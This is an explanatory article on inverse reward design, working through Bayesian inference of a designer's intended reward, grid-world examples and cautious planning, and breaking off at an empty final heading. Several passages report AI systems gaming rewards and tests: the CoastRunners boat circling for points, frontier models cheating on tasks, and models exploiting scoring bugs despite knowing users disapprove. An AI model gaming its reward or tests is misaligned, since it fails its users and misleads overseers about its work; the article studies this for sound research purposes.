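# Learning What People Want from the Reward They Write Down

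## Rewards, planning and the gap between what is written and what is meant

A reward function assigns a number to a robot's behaviour, and a robot that plans or learns with one looks for the behaviour with the highest total. Researchers in this field often use "robot" for any artificial agent, including a program that plays a video game. The person who writes the reward function usually captures only part of what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method of the same name for the robot to infer the rest. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interprets it in light of the situations its author had in mind. The method builds on two older tools, the standard mathematics of planning and a statistical model of how people choose.

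### States, trajectories and weighted sums

The usual mathematical model of a robot's task is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the robot takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in each state, or the probability of each possible action. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Planning means finding the policy with the largest expected total reward.

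To turn a trajectory into a number, designers commonly measure a few of its properties, called features, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. With ξ for the trajectory, φ(ξ) for its features and w for the weights:

reward(ξ) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) described taxi drivers' routes with 22 such features, including the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

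A smaller example is a delivery robot that moves on a grid and whose owner would rather it stayed off the grass. The robot earns 10 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each dirt cell and 3 for each grass cell. It can take two routes.

| Route | Dirt cells | Grass cells | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 3 | 10 − 2 − 9 = −1 |
| Long | 8 | 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The robot goes the long way round. If the owner had set the grass weight at −1, the short route would have earned 5 and the robot would have cut across. The long route earns more at any grass weight below −2, so −3, −5 and −100 all produce the same behaviour on this map. But if a fence lengthens the dirt route to 20 cells, that route earns −10, and a robot with a grass weight of −3 crosses the lawn while one with a weight of −100 still goes round.

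The true reward is the set of weights that would capture what the owner wants, and the robot never sees it directly. The proxy reward is the set of weights the owner writes down, in the role of designer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true reward's ordering of outcomes. Doubling every weight is therefore harmless. Writing −100 instead of the intended −3 does no harm on the first map but sends the robot the wrong way on the fenced one. A designer who had only the first map in mind (the training environment) would have no reason to notice the error before the robot reached the fenced one (a test environment).

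### Limited agents and limited designers

A proxy reward can also differ from the designer's own measure of success for a good reason. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when an agent learns from it. A fitness function scores the agent's whole life history, and the expectation is over a distribution of environments in which the agent might live. The optimal reward function therefore need not resemble the fitness function.

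In one of their experiments it did not. An agent lived for 20,000 steps in a small grid with two boxes. When there was food in a closed box, the agent had to open the box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. Fitness counted meals and nothing else, and no food appeared at all during the first 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues searched some 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalised a hungry agent slightly less while a box stood half open (−0.01) than in the ordinary hungry state (−0.05). An agent with this reward practised opening boxes while they were still empty, and ate as soon as the food arrived. An agent with the best reward tied to eating alone had to start learning at step 10,000 that boxes were worth opening. (Another task in the paper, Hungry Thirsty, later served in a study of how experts write rewards.)

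The advantage comes from the agent's limits. An agent that already knew how the boxes worked would do perfectly well with fitness as its reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when agents are limited in their ability to achieve their goals, a designer can benefit by giving them goals different from the designer's own.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the reward design problem by four things: the true reward, a model of the world that leaves out rewards, the set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and a model of how the agent behaves given each proxy. The designer has to pick a proxy that leads the agent to behave in ways that score well on the true reward.

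In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' 2017 version, "the *system designer* is the bounded agent" instead of the robot, and the proxy differs from the true reward because people make mistakes. This changes what the robot should do with the reward it receives. The agent with the boxes does best to follow its odd reward exactly, since the oddity is there for the agent's benefit. A robot whose reward may contain mistakes has reason to doubt it, and if the robot also knows which situations the designer considered, it can tell when to doubt the reward.

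### Side effects and reward hacking

One standard failure is the negative side effect, in which the designer leaves out something that matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace it to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food and his family. In a weighted sum, a feature that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so a robot maximising the sum will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain from a feature with a nonzero weight.

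The other is reward hacking, in which the robot scores highly on the proxy but does badly on the true reward. The best-known case is a boat race, described by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game CoastRunners to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to meet them as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

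In ordinary racing, points and progress go together, so the score looked like a fair measure of progress, but in the lagoon the two no longer matched. This kind of failure is not sharply distinct from a side effect, since one could equally complain that the score left out the finish line. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, trace the failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding steps on the way to a goal so that the agent learns faster. Here the intermediate rewards changed which policy was best. They add that a weak learning algorithm may never find such a loophole and so may end up closer to what the designer intended. Small errors in a reward therefore matter more as algorithms improve.

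Current systems still do this, at very different rates. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests updated in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to complete ordinary tasks in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen did so in 18.6 percent. The wording of the objective can matter a good deal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33 percent of agents built on frontier models cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted.

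*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models on a modern version of the boat race, a text grid with a circular track and arrow tiles that pay a reward. GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping on and off one tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The prompts did not mention laps, so some of the failure may come from not knowing the aim. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score, which measures the intended behaviour, from about −9 to 22, out of a maximum of roughly 45.

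An AI system may exploit a flawed reward even when it knows what people want. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that some systems exploited bugs in its scoring code. When asked, these systems disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users did not want it. Inferring the intended objective would not help with such a system unless it also acted on what it inferred.

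### Reasoning back from choices to wants

A robot that is to learn the true reward from something a person did has to reason backwards, from the choice to the wants behind it. The standard tool is Bayes' rule:

P(w | evidence) = P(evidence | w) × P(w) / P(evidence)

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gives to the weights w before seeing any evidence. P(evidence | w) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if w were the true weights. The left-hand side is the posterior, the robot's probability for w after seeing the evidence. The denominator is the same for every w and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

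To supply the likelihood, the robot needs a model of how people choose. If it assumed that people always take the best option, a single slip by the person would rule out the true reward for good. A more forgiving assumption is that people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / Σ exp(β × value of each option)

The sum in the denominator runs over everything the person could have chosen, and it is the normalising constant that turns the scores into probabilities. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks well. With the two routes worth 2 and −1, the person picks at random at β = 0, takes the better route 57 percent of the time at β = 0.1, and takes it about 95 percent of the time at β = 1. Mistakes become very rare as β grows further.

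Suppose the delivery robot watches its owner walk the long way round, and that it initially considers two grass weights, −3 and −1, equally plausible. With β = 1, an owner whose weight is −3 takes the long route 95 percent of the time. For an owner whose weight is −1, the long route is worse by 3 points, and they take it only 5 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives −3 a posterior probability of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95 percent. With β = 0.1, the likelihoods are 57 and 43 percent, and the same walk raises the probability of −3 only from 50 to 57 percent. How much the robot learns from one choice depends heavily on β, an assumption about the person that somebody has to supply.

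Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this choice model to the designer. The options are the proxy rewards the designer could have written, and the value of each is the expected true reward that a robot following it would earn in the training environment.

Before 2017 the main use of such models was inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. But far too many reward functions explain the same demonstrations. Any grass weight below −2 explains the owner's detour. So does setting every weight to zero, as Ziebart and colleagues point out, because every trajectory is then optimal.

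Their remedy is the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the ways of spreading probability over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrations, they choose the one that commits itself to nothing further. Where actions have predictable results, it has this form:

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the normalising constant, a sum over all trajectories. This is the same choice model, with whole trajectories as the options and β equal to one. The algorithm adjusts w to make the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible. The expected features under the model then equal the features in the demonstrations, so the learner does as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's actual weights are. This guarantee holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

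Treating whole trajectories as the options, rather than single actions, changes a model's predictions. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Their maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. A model in which the driver chooses one action at a time splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. That model predicts a preference for the separate route that the driver doesn't have. In practice the gap between the models can be small. Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and tested each model on trips not used to fit it. The maximum-entropy model's predicted route overlapped with the driver's for 78.8 percent of the distance, against 77.3 percent for the action-by-action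 model and 72.4 percent for a model that picked the fastest route.

In inverse reward design, the robot observes a written reward function rather than the behaviour it would observe in inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still use the trajectory formula from inverse reinforcement learning to describe what the designer expects a robot to do with each reward the designer might write.

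## Inferring the true reward from the written one: a robot that meets lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce their method with a story about an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to drive to a target and expects it to meet mostly grass lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognise those terrains, then uses its output in a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. Rob then meets lava, which the perception system has no category for. The system produces a meaningless classification, the reward function turns that into an arbitrary number, and Rob may well drive into the lava.

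In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, gave a more ordinary explanation for the mistake. The designer had a park in mind, with dirt paths, grass and pots of gold, and did not realise that the robot would go to all fifty US states, including Hawaii, where there is lava.

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally has no reason to hesitate at the lava, but one that also knows where she tested the reward can infer that she may have meant a different one. Her tests contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in them.

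### The problem the robot has to solve

In the reward design problem, the designer knows the true reward and looks for a proxy. Inverse reward design turns this round. The robot starts with five things and has to work out the true reward:

- the proxy reward that the designer wrote
- the set of proxy rewards that the designer could have written
- a model of the training environment, with its states and actions but no rewards
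- a model of how an agent behaves in that environment under each proxy
- a space of possible true rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a prior over the possible true rewards and aim for a posterior rather than a single best guess. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a later extension of the method, points out that the set of possible true rewards need not be the same as the set of possible proxies. For example, a designer may have to choose from a few preset rewards, none of which is quite what they want.

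The training environment can be a real place. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell imagined a company that builds a household robot, fits out a huge warehouse to resemble the homes the robot might enter, and has its engineers adjust the reward until the robot behaves well there. That company would have an exact record of the training environment. If the designer only imagined the environment, the robot has to estimate it. Hadfield-Menell compared this to following instructions at work. An employee who doesn't know what circumstances the boss is imagining has little basis for interpreting the boss's goals.

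### How the designer chooses

The method assumes that designers choose proxies in the way described earlier, favouring those that would earn more true reward in the training environment. With w for the true weights, w̃ for the written weights and M̃ for the training environment, the likelihood is:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)

Here φ̃ stands for the features that a robot following w̃ would collect on average in the training environment, such as the number of grass cells it would cross. Multiplying these by the true weights gives the expected true reward of that behaviour. The normalising constant adds up the same expression over every proxy v that the designer could have written, where φᵥ stands for the features that v leads to:

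Z̃(w) = Σᵥ exp(β w · φᵥ)

If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w)] × P(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot still has to rescale the results to add up to one.

The written weights enter these formulas only through φ̃, the behaviour they lead to. The robot never checks whether a possible true reward has weights close to the written ones. If two proxies lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, the robot learns the same thing from either.

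To calculate φ̃, the robot also needs to know what kind of agent the designer expected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a maximum-entropy formula, which describes a slightly noisy robot, but other choices work too. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts the same designer model to several environments and has the robot follow a best trajectory for the proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the inference to how people understand each other. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are, although the words do not strictly imply it, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. In statistical models of this effect, a speaker picks words for an imagined listener who takes everything literally, and the real listener reasons back from the words to what the speaker probably meant. In inverse reward design, the designer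 is the speaker, and the imagined listener is a robot that maximises whatever reward it receives.

In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked how far to follow the back and forth that begins once designers know that the robot does not take them literally. Hadfield-Menell agreed that a designer who thought harder about deployment might write a different proxy. But he thought that if designers realise the training environment lacks something, the best thing they can do is add it, and he saw little reason to study the problem unless people are limited.

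### Three possible rewards

In a small example of the calculation, the designer could have written any of three rewards, and the robot gives each of them an equal prior probability of being the true one. The training environment has two routes to the target. Route A crosses 6 dirt cells, and route B crosses 2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells. The designer writes w₁, expects the robot to take the best route, and has a β of 1.

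| Reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Value of route A | Value of route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (written) | −1 | −3 | 0 | −6 | −8 |
| w₂ | −1 | −3 | −8 | −6 | −8 |
| w₃ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −6 | −3 |

A robot that follows w₁ or w₂ takes route A, and a robot that follows w₃ takes route B. If w₁ is the true reward, the designer's three options are therefore worth −6, −6 and −8. The probability of writing w₁ is

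e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.468

If w₂ is the true reward, the three options have the same values, because neither route touches lava, and the probability is again 0.468. If w₃ is the true reward, the options are worth −6, −6 and −3, and the probability of writing w₁ is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻³) = 0.045

With equal priors, the robot divides each of these by their total to get the posterior, which is about 0.477 for w₁, 0.477 for w₂ and 0.046 for w₃.

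Route A is worth −6 under all three rewards, so the numerators are identical and only the normalising constants differ. If w₃ were the true reward, the designer could have got a much better route by writing w₃. The robot therefore treats the designer's choice not to write w₃ as evidence against it.

The robot has learned that its designer probably dislikes grass. It has learned nothing that separates w₁ from w₂, even though the designer wrote down w₁, which has a lava weight of exactly zero. The overall probability of a lava weight of −8 rises from 0.333 to 0.477, but only because w₃, which is now unlikely, happens to have a lava weight of zero. If we added a fourth reward with w₃'s grass weight and a lava weight of −8, both as a possible truth and as a possible proxy, the two lava weights would be equally likely.

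Assuming a more reliable designer, which means a higher β, does not help the robot decide between w₁ and w₂. At β = 2, the probability of w₃ falls to about 0.0025, and w₁ and w₂ remain tied at about 0.499 each. As β grows without limit, their probabilities approach one half each. A higher β makes the robot more confident that the designer chose a good proxy for the training environment, but w₁ and w₂ are equally good there.

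A training environment with lava would help. Suppose the designer's map had a third route, C, with 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell. A robot following w₁ or w₃ would take C, since it would lose only 2 points under either reward. A robot following w₂ would stay on route A, because it would lose 10 points on C. A designer who wrote w₁ for this map would be choosing to send the robot across lava. With β = 1, the posterior becomes about 0.491 for w₁, 0.018 for w₂ and 0.491 for w₃. The same written weights are now strong evidence that lava is harmless, but they no longer give any information about grass, because the robot would take C under both w₁ and w₃.

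Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula is stricter than their informal description, which says that the robot should treat two rewards as equally likely if they would produce similar behaviour in the training environment. Suppose the true weights were (−0.1, −0.3, 0), a tenth of those in w₁. Route A would still be best, but only by 0.2 points, so the designer would choose among the three proxies almost at random. The probability of writing w₁ would be 0.355 instead of 0.468. Two rewards are sure to fit the evidence equally well only if they give the same point differences between the training routes, as w₁ and w₂ do.

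Multiplying all the true weights by ten also changes the likelihood in the same way as multiplying β by ten, so the robot cannot tell from one written reward whether the designer is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

### Why the exact calculation is hard

With three possible proxies, the robot had to plan three routes. But a real designer can write any combination of weights. Even with only ten features and ten possible values for each weight, there would be ten billion proxies, and the normalising constant has a term for each. To calculate a single term, the robot has to solve a planning problem to work out what an agent following that proxy would do in the training environment.

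The denominator in Bayes' rule causes no such trouble, because it cancels when the robot compares two possible true rewards. But Z̃(w) measures how well the designer could have done if w were the true reward, so it depends on w and does not cancel. In the example, it was the only thing that separated w₃ from the others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the likelihood doubly intractable, a term they take from work on sampling methods, because the robot must sum over all possible proxies and each term requires solving a planning problem.

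They offer two approximations. One keeps the sum over proxies but shortens it, and the other replaces it with a sum over trajectories.

### Sampling a few proxies

The shorter sum uses a finite sample of proxies, w₀ to w₍N−1₎, in place of all possible ones. The robot proceeds as follows:

1. It draws the sample, solves the planning problem for each proxy in it, and records the resulting features φᵢ.
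2. It does the same for the written proxy, which gives φ̃.
3. For each possible true reward w that it wants to evaluate, it works out what a robot following w itself would do in the training environment. This gives φ_w.
4. It calculates the approximate normalising constant below, divides exp(β w · φ̃) by it, and multiplies by the prior.

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φᵢ)

The robot needs to compute the features φᵢ only once, however many true rewards it evaluates. Hadfield-Menell (2021) notes in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, that each new candidate therefore requires solving about one planning problem. This is practical in a small grid world but can be far too slow in a large environment.

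The team included the extra term for w itself, even though w is a possible true reward and not one of the sampled proxies, because they found by experiment that it helped. Hadfield-Menell suggests that it helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often accounts for most of the total, and no achievable behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour of a robot that maximises w.

The three-reward example supports this explanation. Suppose the sample contains only w₁. Without the extra term, every possible true reward has a normalising constant of e⁻⁶, because route A is worth −6 under all of them. The likelihoods are then all equal and the robot learns nothing, because nothing in its sample shows that the designer could have had route B. With the extra term, the constant for w₃ includes e⁻³, the value of the route w₃ would have produced. The posterior is then 0.477, 0.477 and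 0.045, which is almost exactly right even though the sample contains only one reward.

Anyone who implements the method should be careful with this formula, because its first term differs between copies of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper. One copy has w · φ_w, with no exponential. The conference proceedings version has exp(w · φ_w), without β. The web version and Hadfield-Menell's thesis both have exp(β w · φ_w).

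Of the three versions of the term, only the one with both the exponential and β fits the rest of the derivation. The version without an exponential must be a misprint. With w₁ as the only sampled proxy, it would give w₁ a normalising constant of −6 + e⁻⁶, or about −5.998, and so a negative probability. The error in the version without β is harder to spot because it makes no difference at β = 1. At β = 2, it gives w₃ a probability of about 0.024, which is ten times too high. Leaving out β also makes the result depend on arbitrary choices in how the designer counts features, a problem the full method avoids.

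### Treating the proxy as demonstrations

The other approximation changes what the normalising constant adds up. Instead of asking how well the designer could have done with other proxies, the robot asks how good the possible trajectories in the training environment are:

Z(w) = ( Σ over trajectories ξ of exp(w · φ(ξ)) )^β

The approximate posterior is exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w), multiplied by the prior. This is the posterior from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is easiest to see if one takes β outside:

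exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w) = ( exp(w · φ̃) / Σ over ξ of exp(w · φ(ξ)) )^β

The expression in the brackets is the probability that a demonstrator with true weights w would produce a trajectory with features φ̃. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β independent demonstrations of this kind.

The robot can therefore proceed as if the designer had shown it what to do. It plans with the written reward in the training environment and records the features of the resulting behaviour. It then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if it had observed β demonstrations with those features. A larger β corresponds to more trust in the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find it unsurprising that this works, because they see a proxy as merely a statement about what behaviour is good in the training environment.

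This also makes the computation more practical. The robot no longer has to plan separately for every proxy. The number of possible trajectories can be enormous, but inverse reinforcement learning methods can sum over them efficiently, step by step, without listing each one.

In the example, the two routes are the only trajectories. With β = 1, the likelihood is 0.881 for each of w₁ and w₂ and 0.047 for w₃. The posterior is then about 0.487 for each of w₁ and w₂ and 0.026 for w₃, compared with the exact values of 0.477 and 0.046.

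The maximum-entropy approximation gives w₃ a lower probability than the exact method does because it counts each route once, whereas the exact method counts each proxy. Two of the three proxies lead to route A, so under the exact method a designer who preferred route B had two wrong proxies to choose from and one right one. If exactly one proxy led to each route, the two methods would agree at β = 1.

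This difference can become large. Suppose the designer had 21 proxies to choose from, 20 leading to route A and one to route B, while the robot still considered only the original three rewards as candidates for the true reward. The exact posterior for w₃ would rise to 0.20, because a fallible designer could easily pick one of the 20 route-A proxies by mistake. The maximum-entropy posterior would stay at 0.026. Which answer is more sensible depends on whether the designer really chose from that list. If it contains many variants the designer never considered, the exact method weakens the evidence for no good reason.

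The assumption about the agent matters too, though less in this case. If the designer had expected the noisy robot of the original paper, which follows route A only 88 percent of the time under w₁, the exact posterior would be 0.464, 0.464 and 0.072. A good proxy makes less difference to a noisy robot's behaviour, so the choice of proxy is slightly weaker evidence about the true reward.

Hadfield-Menell argues that a proxy reward is useful even if the robot treats it as a stand-in for demonstrations, because people often cannot give the demonstrations themselves. For example, nobody can directly control all the motors of a robot arm with seven joints. In practice, people demonstrate a movement by marking a series of points and leaving a controller to steer the arm between them, and he regards those points as already a kind of proxy reward. A written reward lets someone choose from a wide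 range of behaviours without performing any of them. It also always makes some sense as an instruction, because following it would be best if it were the true reward.

### Why shifting the features makes no difference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the posterior over true rewards does not change if every trajectory in the training environment gains the same fixed amount of each feature. This holds for both the exact posterior and the maximum-entropy version.

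Suppose the robot always has to cross two grass cells at the garden gate before it can choose a route. Route A now has 6 dirt cells and 2 grass cells, and route B has 2 dirt cells and 4 grass cells. Both routes score lower than before under every reward, but A still leads by 2 points under w₁ and w₂, and B by 3 points under w₃. A robot that plans with any of these rewards therefore takes the same route as before. A designer would choose the same reward, and the robot should draw the same conclusion from it.

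The proof is short. Let φ₀ be the fixed amount that each trajectory gains. Planning does not change, so the features of the written proxy become φ̃ + φ₀, and the features of every other proxy also increase by φ₀. The numerator of the likelihood becomes

exp(β w · (φ̃ + φ₀)) = exp(β w · φ₀) × exp(β w · φ̃)

Each term of Z̃(w) gains the same factor, exp(β w · φ₀), which cancels. In the maximum-entropy version, each term of the sum over trajectories gains a factor of exp(w · φ₀). Raising the sum to the power β turns this into exp(β w · φ₀), which again cancels. In the conference version of the sampled formula, the first term lacks β, so its factor is exp(w · φ₀), which does not cancel unless β is 1.

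At the gate, a robot that ignored the normalising constant would prefer whichever reward gave the highest score to the behaviour it expected of itself. That behaviour is now worth −12 under w₁ and w₂ and −7 under w₃, so the robot would wrongly give w₃ a probability of 0.99. This would happen only because w₃ penalises grass less and every route crosses some grass. Likewise, adding points to every possible trajectory would be enough to make a reward look more plausible. The normalising constant removes this bias by comparing the behaviour the designer chose with the alternatives.

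The result also means that the designer can set the zero point of a feature anywhere. A robot that measures height above sea level and one that measures height above the garden path infer the same thing about what their designer wants, as long as all trajectories last equally long. Hadfield-Menell explained in the AXRP interview that a robot also can't learn whether a constant has been added to the whole reward function, because the constant doesn't change the designer's choices. This does no harm during the inference, but it became a problem when he first tried to make a robot plan cautiously with the inferred reward.

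### The reviewers' questions and the choice of prior

Three anonymous reviewers read a draft of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper for the 2017 NIPS conference. Reviewer 2 liked the idea but had trouble with the mathematics, and feared "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper." The draft described a normalising constant that ranged over possible proxies, but the reviewer objected that the denominator in Bayes' rule is an integral over possible true rewards.

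The integral over true rewards cancels when the robot compares candidates, leaving the integral over proxies. The published version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper makes this fairly clear by explaining that the difficulty lies in the normalised probability of the proxy given the true reward, and by writing out Z̃(w) in full. Reviewer 2 said they understood the section much better after the clarification and changed their score.

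The reviewer misunderstood partly because they believed that true rewards and proxies belong to the same space. The formal definition distinguishes them only by a tilde over the letter, and Reviewer 1 also found the notation hard to read. Confusing the two sets does no harm in the three-reward example, where they are the same, but it would matter in the example with 21 proxies and three possible true rewards.

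Reviewer 3 asked whether the method needs the maximum-entropy assumption, given that the designer has already supplied a reward function. The published paper does not address this directly, but Hadfield-Menell's thesis states that the agent model can be any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The calculation with a best-route planner shows this, since it uses no maximum-entropy assumption until the approximation. The robot still needs some assumption about how the designer makes mistakes. If designers never made mistakes, the robot could only separate the possible true rewards for which the written proxy is among the best choices from the rest.

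Reviewer 1 asked for a discussion of how much computation the approximations require. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that solving planning problems is a bottleneck, and the account of the computation needed per candidate is in the thesis.

Reviewer 2's other, more important question was what to do about the prior. It matters more because the prior alone determines what the robot ends up believing about lava. If the robot had started out believing that w₁ was nine times as likely as w₂, it would still believe that afterwards. The published paper gives no general method for choosing a prior, but it warns that inference cannot perform well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if a robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice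 wants.

Reviewer 2 also pointed out that the prior should depend on the training environment unless the team made a further assumption, but the published formula still uses a prior that is independent of it. This simplification discards evidence. Hadfield-Menell said in the AXRP interview that people do not select test environments at random and tend to choose ones that communicate what they think is important. A company that builds a test track with a lava pit probably cares about lava, and a robot could suspect this before anyone had specified any reward weights.

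The team used a Gaussian prior, a symmetric bell curve, "because we're being lazy", Hadfield-Menell said in the same interview. He would have preferred a prior that gives more weight to catastrophic failures. Filan observed that fatter tails would not be enough if they were symmetric, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that only the tail on the bad side should be heavy. Under a symmetric prior centred on zero, unfamiliar terrain is as likely to be wonderful as terrible. Hadfield-Menell's example of wonderful terrain was a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to the gold. The two possibilities balance out on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward under this posterior may still drive through the lava, and any reluctance to do so has to come from how it plans.

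## Acting on an uncertain reward: the Lavaland experiments

Inverse reward design gives the robot a posterior over possible true rewards, but the robot still has to choose a route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues decided against having it take the route with the highest expected reward, because that choice ignores the uncertainty in the posterior.

### The average and the worst case

If the reward is a weighted sum, averaging over the posterior comes to the same thing as averaging the weights:

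E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

A robot that maximises expected reward behaves like one that is certain of the posterior mean. It treats a lava weight known to be −4 the same as one equally likely to be 0 or −8.

In the three-reward example, the designer wrote w₁ for a training map without lava. Suppose the robot now arrives on a test map where route C crosses 1 dirt cell and 1 lava cell, and route D crosses 5 dirt cells.

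| Reward | Posterior probability | Value of route C | Value of route D |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (written) | 0.477 | −1 | −5 |
| w₂ | 0.477 | −9 | −5 |
| w₃ | 0.046 | −1 | −5 |
| Posterior mean | | −4.82 | −5 |
| Worst case | | −9 | −5 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward also crosses it, but the expected reward for doing so is only 0.18 points higher than for the best alternative. A robot that judges each route by its worst possible reward takes route D.

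The expected values are this close only because none of the three rewards favours lava. Suppose we add a fourth reward, w₄, as both a possible true reward and a possible proxy, and it matches w₁ except for a lava weight of +8. The robot then gives w₁, w₂ and w₄ a probability of 0.319 each, and the mean lava weight is zero. Route C is now worth −1 on average, though its worst case is still −9. The robot that maximises expected reward therefore chooses to cross the lava, by a margin of 4 points.

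Other rules fall between these extremes. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a robot learn from demonstrations in a grid world with one tile of unknown reward. If the robot uses the mean of the posterior, it crosses the tile, because crossing is worth 8.0 and going round is worth only 5.2. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the robot goes round.

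In the three-reward example, route C has a standard deviation of about 4 points and route D has none. Subtracting just a twentieth of a standard deviation makes the robot choose D. Subtracting two standard deviations gives C a value of −12.8, which is lower than its value under any of the three rewards. A standard deviation also counts possible gains as risk, so adding w₄ would make C look riskier.

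Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers the whole range. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. With τ for the setting that controls caution, the cautious value of an option is:

cautious value = −τ log E[exp(−reward / τ)]

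The formula gives the mean when τ is very large and approaches the worst case as τ approaches zero. For route C, the mean is −4.82, the value at τ = 4 is −6.59, and the worst case is −9. Averaging and worst-case planning are therefore two settings of one rule, though the formula does not determine how cautious a robot should be.

### Two worst-case rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have their robot plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and considers only those. It needs a limit because a Gaussian prior gives every lava weight, however extreme, some probability, so the full posterior has no worst case. The sample size affects how cautious the robot is. A sample of ten from the three-reward posterior would include the unlikely w₃ about 38 percent of the time, and a much larger sample would almost always include it.

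They tried two versions of the rule. In the trajectory-wide version, the robot finds the worst reward for each whole trajectory and picks the trajectory where this worst value is highest:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ)

In the per-step version, the robot takes the worst value of each state separately and adds these up:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ)

The per-step rule is more conservative because a different reward can be the worst one at each step. Suppose one sampled reward penalises only lava, at −8 per cell, and another penalises only ice, also at −8 per cell. A route across one cell of each is worth −8 under either reward, and therefore −8 under the trajectory-wide rule, but it is worth −16 under the per-step rule. If the alternative is a detour worth −10 under both rules, only the per-step robot takes it.

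The per-step rule is also easier to plan with because it gives each state a single pessimistic reward, so ordinary planning methods work. The trajectory-wide value can't be broken down by state, so the team had to use linear programming.

In a preliminary comparison, the choice between these two rules made the biggest difference, and the per-step rule was much more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling explains this. A reward that penalises both lava and ice may be plausible but missing from a small sample. The trajectory-wide rule needs that reward to be in the sample, whereas the per-step rule can rely on one reward that penalises lava and another that penalises ice. If this is right, the extra pessimism partly makes up for a rough approximation of the posterior.

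### The zero-point problem

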